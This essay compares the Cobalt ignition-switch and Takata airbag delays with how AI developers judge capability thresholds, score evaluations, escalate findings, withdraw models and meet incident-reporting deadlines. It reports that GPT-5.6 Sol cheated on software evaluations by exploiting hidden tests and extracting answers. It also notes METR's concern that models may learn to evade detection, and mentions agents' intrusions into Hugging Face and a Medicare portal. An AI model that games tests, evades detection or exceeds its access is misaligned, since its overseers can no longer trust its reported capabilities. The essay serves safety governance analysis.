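Some of the reasons for GM's and Takata's delays apply to AI developers better than others. A developer's safety evidence usually comes from its own evaluations, before anyone has been harmed, so the comparable delay is the time between a worrying result and a decision to restrict the model or stop work on it.

### A label that decides which rules apply

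In November 2004 GM's engineers classified the Cobalt's stalls as a non-safety problem, and from then on any fix had to justify its cost. An AI developer makes a similar decision when it judges whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, because the safeguards it promised are required only if the model has crossed it.

One such judgement is now in dispute at Anthropic, whose safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. METR tested Claude Opus 5.5 to assess whether AI was dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research, and published a summary in September (METR, 2026). METR did not intend the tests to verify compliance with any threshold, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

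METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, on her own reading of the report and of Anthropic's policy, the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Her comment appears in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish promised a report within weeks on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

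METR's measurement alone can't establish whether the acceleration is "dramatic". If the word meant at least twice the earlier pace, for example, there would be a roughly even chance, given METR's interval, that the true figure is that high. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caveat that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the current pace look more dramatic by comparison than it is.

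Cotra could make her argument only because Anthropic had published its threshold in advance. GM never published the criteria its engineers used to classify a stall as a nuisance, so outsiders who disagreed with the label could not show that GM had misapplied its own rule.

AI developers have also sometimes handled doubt better than GM did. GM treated the stalls as harmless until shown otherwise, whereas Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model had reached a capability threshold. A developer that always takes this approach is much less likely to repeat GM's 2004 mistake. But the approach works only for dangers the developer has already defined. OpenAI, for example, had no test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o.

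### Three answers from one test

An evaluation can also leave it unclear whether a model has crossed a threshold. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time.

The model often cheated. On one task, its intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about a hidden set of tests. On another, it extracted source code that showed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same software.

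The result depended on how METR scored these attempts, as Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports.

| Treatment of the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's standard rule | 11.3 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours (confidence interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures robust. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and the test set was too easy to support the higher ones. Only five of the set's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR nevertheless concluded that the model did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, a conclusion that can't have rested on the time horizon alone.

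How an evaluator scores cheating can determine whether a model is classified as needing extra safeguards. Suppose a developer has promised those safeguards once a model solves half of 20 long tasks. The model solves six honestly, fails eight and cheats on six. It scores 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 43 per cent if the evaluator drops those tasks, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success, which is the only score that triggers the safeguards.

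The Cobalt's crash data were ambiguous because investigators didn't know that GM had changed the switch. Taking two switches apart revealed the change. METR could resolve part of its problem in a similar way, by repairing the faulty tasks and checking whether the model can solve them without cheating. The rest of the problem depends on what the test is for. A model that breaks into a test to get the answer hasn't shown that it can do the assigned work, but it has shown a different skill that may be more dangerous.

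METR's standard rule is a sensible way to compare models, since it gives no credit for work a model didn't do. But it produces the lowest estimate of what the model can do, which is the wrong direction to err in when checking for a danger threshold. A cautious developer would have to plan for one of the higher estimates, or treat the evaluation as inconclusive and act as though the model might be above the threshold.

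A developer that chooses the scoring rule after seeing the results can also choose the classification. *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), describes a similar mistake at Silicon Valley Bank. An internal stress test showed that a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank's bond portfolio, and its risk staff responded by changing core assumptions in the model. About two and a half years later, the bank had to sell bonds at a loss, which set off the run that destroyed it. METR, by contrast, published all three results and endorsed none.

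Good test results are also harder to interpret for AI models than for airbags. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated so openly, because worse problems would probably also have come to light. But METR warned that if future models misbehave much less, they may have learned to evade detection. Takata's engineers didn't have this problem, because an inflator can't detect a test and change its behavior.

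Waiting for more data also helps an AI developer less than it helped GM, which got more crash records for the same cars each year. Models change so quickly that tests become too easy for them. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) described the capabilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure.

### Who can stop the work

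At GM, three vice presidents could order a recall, but they heard only the cases that Product Investigations brought to them, and Product Investigations kept the ignition switch out of the recall process for 532 days. The equivalent question for an AI developer is who can bring a safety finding to the person who can halt training, testing or a release.

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or someone he designates decides, and the board can reverse the decision. But before the Hugging Face attack, what some employees knew about the agents' message board did not reach the leaders of the incident response. As at GM, the information was delayed before it reached the formal process, though for weeks rather than the year and a half at GM.

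Kroll and colleagues list safety reviewers' lack of veto power as one of the ways old mistakes recur in AI. They describe this as a general pattern and don't document it at particular developers. They also point out that permission to raise a concern achieves little unless the organisation has agreed beforehand to treat it as decisive. GM's electrical engineer was free to name the switch as the probable cause in 2012, and did so within a day, but nothing obliged his superiors to act.

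Their best example of such an agreement comes from the reliability engineers who keep large websites running. A team decides in advance how much failure it will tolerate. If the target is 99.9 per cent availability, the service may be down for about 43 minutes in 30 days. Once the service has been down that long, the team holds back new features. Executives can override the rule, but doing so requires a written review. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that this works partly because outages cost the company money. Where safety conflicts with the company's interests, they think regulators or other outsiders have to enforce the commitment.

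A finding that reaches the right person may not help if that person doesn't understand it. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) describe a chief executive who relies on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on safety engineers. They propose that whoever makes the decision should sign a statement of what they understand themselves and what they are taking on trust. The statement would also record whether the decision depends on each gap in their understanding.

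A team of four tried the method in a 12-week exercise, playing roles at a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for its products. The team could not justify the original plan and narrowed the decision to whether the company should invest in further safeguards and evidence. Writing the statements also made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a safety case they had helped write. The team devised tests of a decision-maker's understanding but didn't run them, so nobody yet knows whether the method improves real decisions.

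The method would have had mixed effects at GM. It might have exposed how little the staff who dismissed the stalls in 2005 knew about what the car did when it lost power. But people can only write down the gaps they think of, and the staff seem not to have thought of the airbags. In 2012 the method could even have done harm. Barrett and colleagues say that a gap can be a reason not to decide if the decision depends on it. That is safe before a product's release, when not deciding keeps it off the market. But GM's cars were already on the road, and waiting for a complete root cause left drivers exposed to the defect.

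### Lawyers and the written record

There is little evidence that legal exposure affects what AI developers write down about safety. GM had a list of words to avoid, a habit of taking no notes at safety meetings, and outside lawyers who warned about damaging documents. Kroll and colleagues say that AI companies route findings about harm through their legal and public relations departments, but cite no internal documents.

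The closest known parallel comes from an antitrust case. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta, ruling in the US government's search case against Google, wrote that the company had trained its employees not to create bad evidence. Google also develops AI models, so at least one AI developer has had this practice. But the ruling does not show that Google's AI researchers leave risks out of their reports.

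Lawyers influence what outsiders publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. In its longer report on Anthropic, METR said the company had removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. McCandlish defended the cuts by saying the material was commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. Neither reason is fear of a lawsuit, but readers are just as unable to check the findings.

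The lack of similar public documents from AI developers is weak evidence that none exist. The public learned of GM's word list only six years after GM wrote it, through NHTSA's consent order. If an AI developer had a similar list today, it might become public only through a lawsuit or an investigation.

### The argument from earlier disasters

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI developers are prone to drift towards failure as NASA did before the Challenger disaster. They identify four mechanisms in Challenger, the 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, then look for each one at AI companies. Most of these mechanisms are also easy to find in the car cases.

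| Mechanism | Earlier disaster | Claimed parallel in AI | Car cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to produce | Engineers at a NASA contractor had to prove that a launch was unsafe | Safety tests might hold up a release | Takata's production deadlines were fixed |
| False assurance from success | Shuttles returned safely with damaged seals | Each release without a catastrophe makes the next easier to approve | Drier states had few ruptures, so carmakers left them out |
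| Knowledge that doesn't reach those in charge | Reactor operators handled anomalies informally | Researchers' concerns may not influence releases | GM's investigators did not know the switch was below specification |
| Weak outside oversight | Boeing employees did much of the regulator's safety analysis | Developers define, run and enforce their own tests | NHTSA reviewed Cobalt airbag failures in 2007 and opened no investigation |

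This close fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because mechanisms this broad would probably fit many companies that never had a disaster. Barkett and colleagues chose their three cases for the quality of the records, and say the cases show how drift works, not how often it ends in failure. Their evidence on AI comes from published research, the public departures of safety researchers and OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face attack. They concede that "consistency is not proof", since the same evidence would fit organisations that are learning under difficult conditions.

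One possible way to tell whether AI developers are learning or drifting is to look at what prompts them to revise their safety policies. If they are learning, revisions should follow new safety information. If they are drifting, revisions should follow competitors' moves and make the policies more permissive. The test is useful but imperfect, because a rival's powerful new model is both a competitive threat and new information about what AI can do.

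Barkett and colleagues also stress that drift can happen without anyone acting in bad faith, so their argument explains only part of the car history. GM's engineers in 2005 seem to have been well-meaning people following a routine. But Takata's executives deliberately falsified test results, and prosecutors said that GM's staff deliberately kept the switch out of the recall process in 2012. Better awareness of drift would not stop an AI developer's staff from doing the same. Outsiders would need access to the original test data to check the results.

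Kroll and colleagues reach similar conclusions from six recurring failures, including poor perception of risk, constant rush and a culture that discourages bad news. Their most relevant lesson for GM is that safe components do not make a safe system, because the danger came from the switch's effect on the airbags. They match published studies of accidents with examples from AI. The agreement between the two papers adds little support, because both draw on the same disasters and on Vaughan's study of Challenger. Kroll and colleagues also reject the focus on hypothetical future AI and concentrate on systems already in use, so their argument applies less directly to capability thresholds.

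### Withdrawing a model

Developers can act much faster than carmakers if they run the model on their own computers. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) notes that Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay within 16 hours and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days.

A developer can also take smaller steps, such as blocking particular users, limiting how many requests they make, filtering dangerous outputs or switching off the model's access to other software. Most of GM's reasons for waiting in 2012 and 2013 don't apply here. The developer needs no new parts, and it can often remedy the problem by restoring an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did when it withdrew its GPT-4o update.

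This advantage disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because anyone can keep a copy. O'Brien and colleagues also worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw a model as customers come to depend on it. Tay and Galactica were easy to withdraw because they hadn't been available long enough for anyone to build much on them. Shutting down a model that runs customer services or hospital software could itself cause harm, which gives the developer a defensible reason to wait.

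Competition may make AI developers slower to act. A carmaker that recalls one car can keep selling its others, while an AI developer that pauses its main project may lose customers to a rival's newer model. O'Brien and colleagues predict that cautious companies will fall behind unless the industry acts together. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, while METR was still gathering evidence that his own company had roughly doubled its pace. His call may still have been sincere, because a company can want everyone to slow down but be unwilling to do so alone.

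Faster progress also makes a given delay more serious. If a developer's models are improving twice as fast as before, a 20-month delay like GM's covers as much progress as 40 months did earlier. By the end, the developer would have a very different product from the one that prompted the warning.

### Harm before a pattern

GM and Takata could have noticed the pattern as crashes accumulated. A developer worried that its model could help someone build a weapon has no such series of incidents to learn from, and the first incident might kill more people than all the faulty switches and inflators combined.

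A record without catastrophes is poor evidence that an AI model is safe. A model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year would have about a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without one (0.99¹⁰). If developers waited for a pattern of failures, as carmakers did after the first inflators ruptured, they would have to accept several catastrophes to learn the rate.

But the lack of accidents also makes it hard to tell whether a precaution was necessary. Engineers can cut open an old inflator that Honda has recalled and look for damaged propellant, but when a developer shelves a model, nobody learns whether it was dangerous. A developer could waste much effort on false alarms without knowing it, and its staff might come to distrust the tests.

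AI developers can probably carry out a decision faster than GM could, because they control the product and have often written down in advance what should trigger action. But they may find it harder to recognise the danger, because they have no crashes to learn from and their models may behave differently in tests than in use.

### What starts the deadline

Lawmakers have begun to set reporting deadlines for AI developers, and each deadline starts from a different event.

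| Rule | Time allowed | What starts it |
|---|---|---|
| US five-day rule for cars | Five working days | The maker or NHTSA determines that a defect is safety-related |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers a critical safety incident |
| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in 2025 | 72 hours | The developer learns of an incident, or of facts that support a reasonable belief in one |
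| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |

California's "discovers" is stricter than the "determines" in the carmakers' rule, because a company can discover something without holding a meeting. Prosecutors in the GM case also preferred "discovers". New York's "reasonable belief" is stricter still, since it covers a developer that has the facts but avoids drawing the conclusion. However, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's act in December 2025, her office said the 72 hours start when a developer determines that an incident occurred. If regulators read the law that way, they will recreate the loophole that GM used. The act takes effect in January 2027.

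The EU's AI Act only requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The code, which companies sign voluntarily, sets specific deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI had recorded its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal by August 12, so a five-day limit would have required a report by August 17, which was 24 days before the company wrote to the Australian agency. But a report under the code goes to regulators, who would still have had to warn the agency.

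The five-day rule requires a carmaker to report a safety defect even if nobody has crashed. The AI rules are narrower in that their deadlines apply to incidents, and California defines most critical incidents by harm that has already happened, such as a loss of control that kills or injures someone. The main exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so it would probably count only if it fit this exception.

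An alarming evaluation result is the nearest equivalent of GM's torque tests in May 2012, but it would not start any of these deadlines by itself. California partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to report to the state, normally every three months, with summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. Carmakers file early-warning reports on a similar schedule, but those reports consist mostly of counts, while AI developers summarise their own judgement of the risk.
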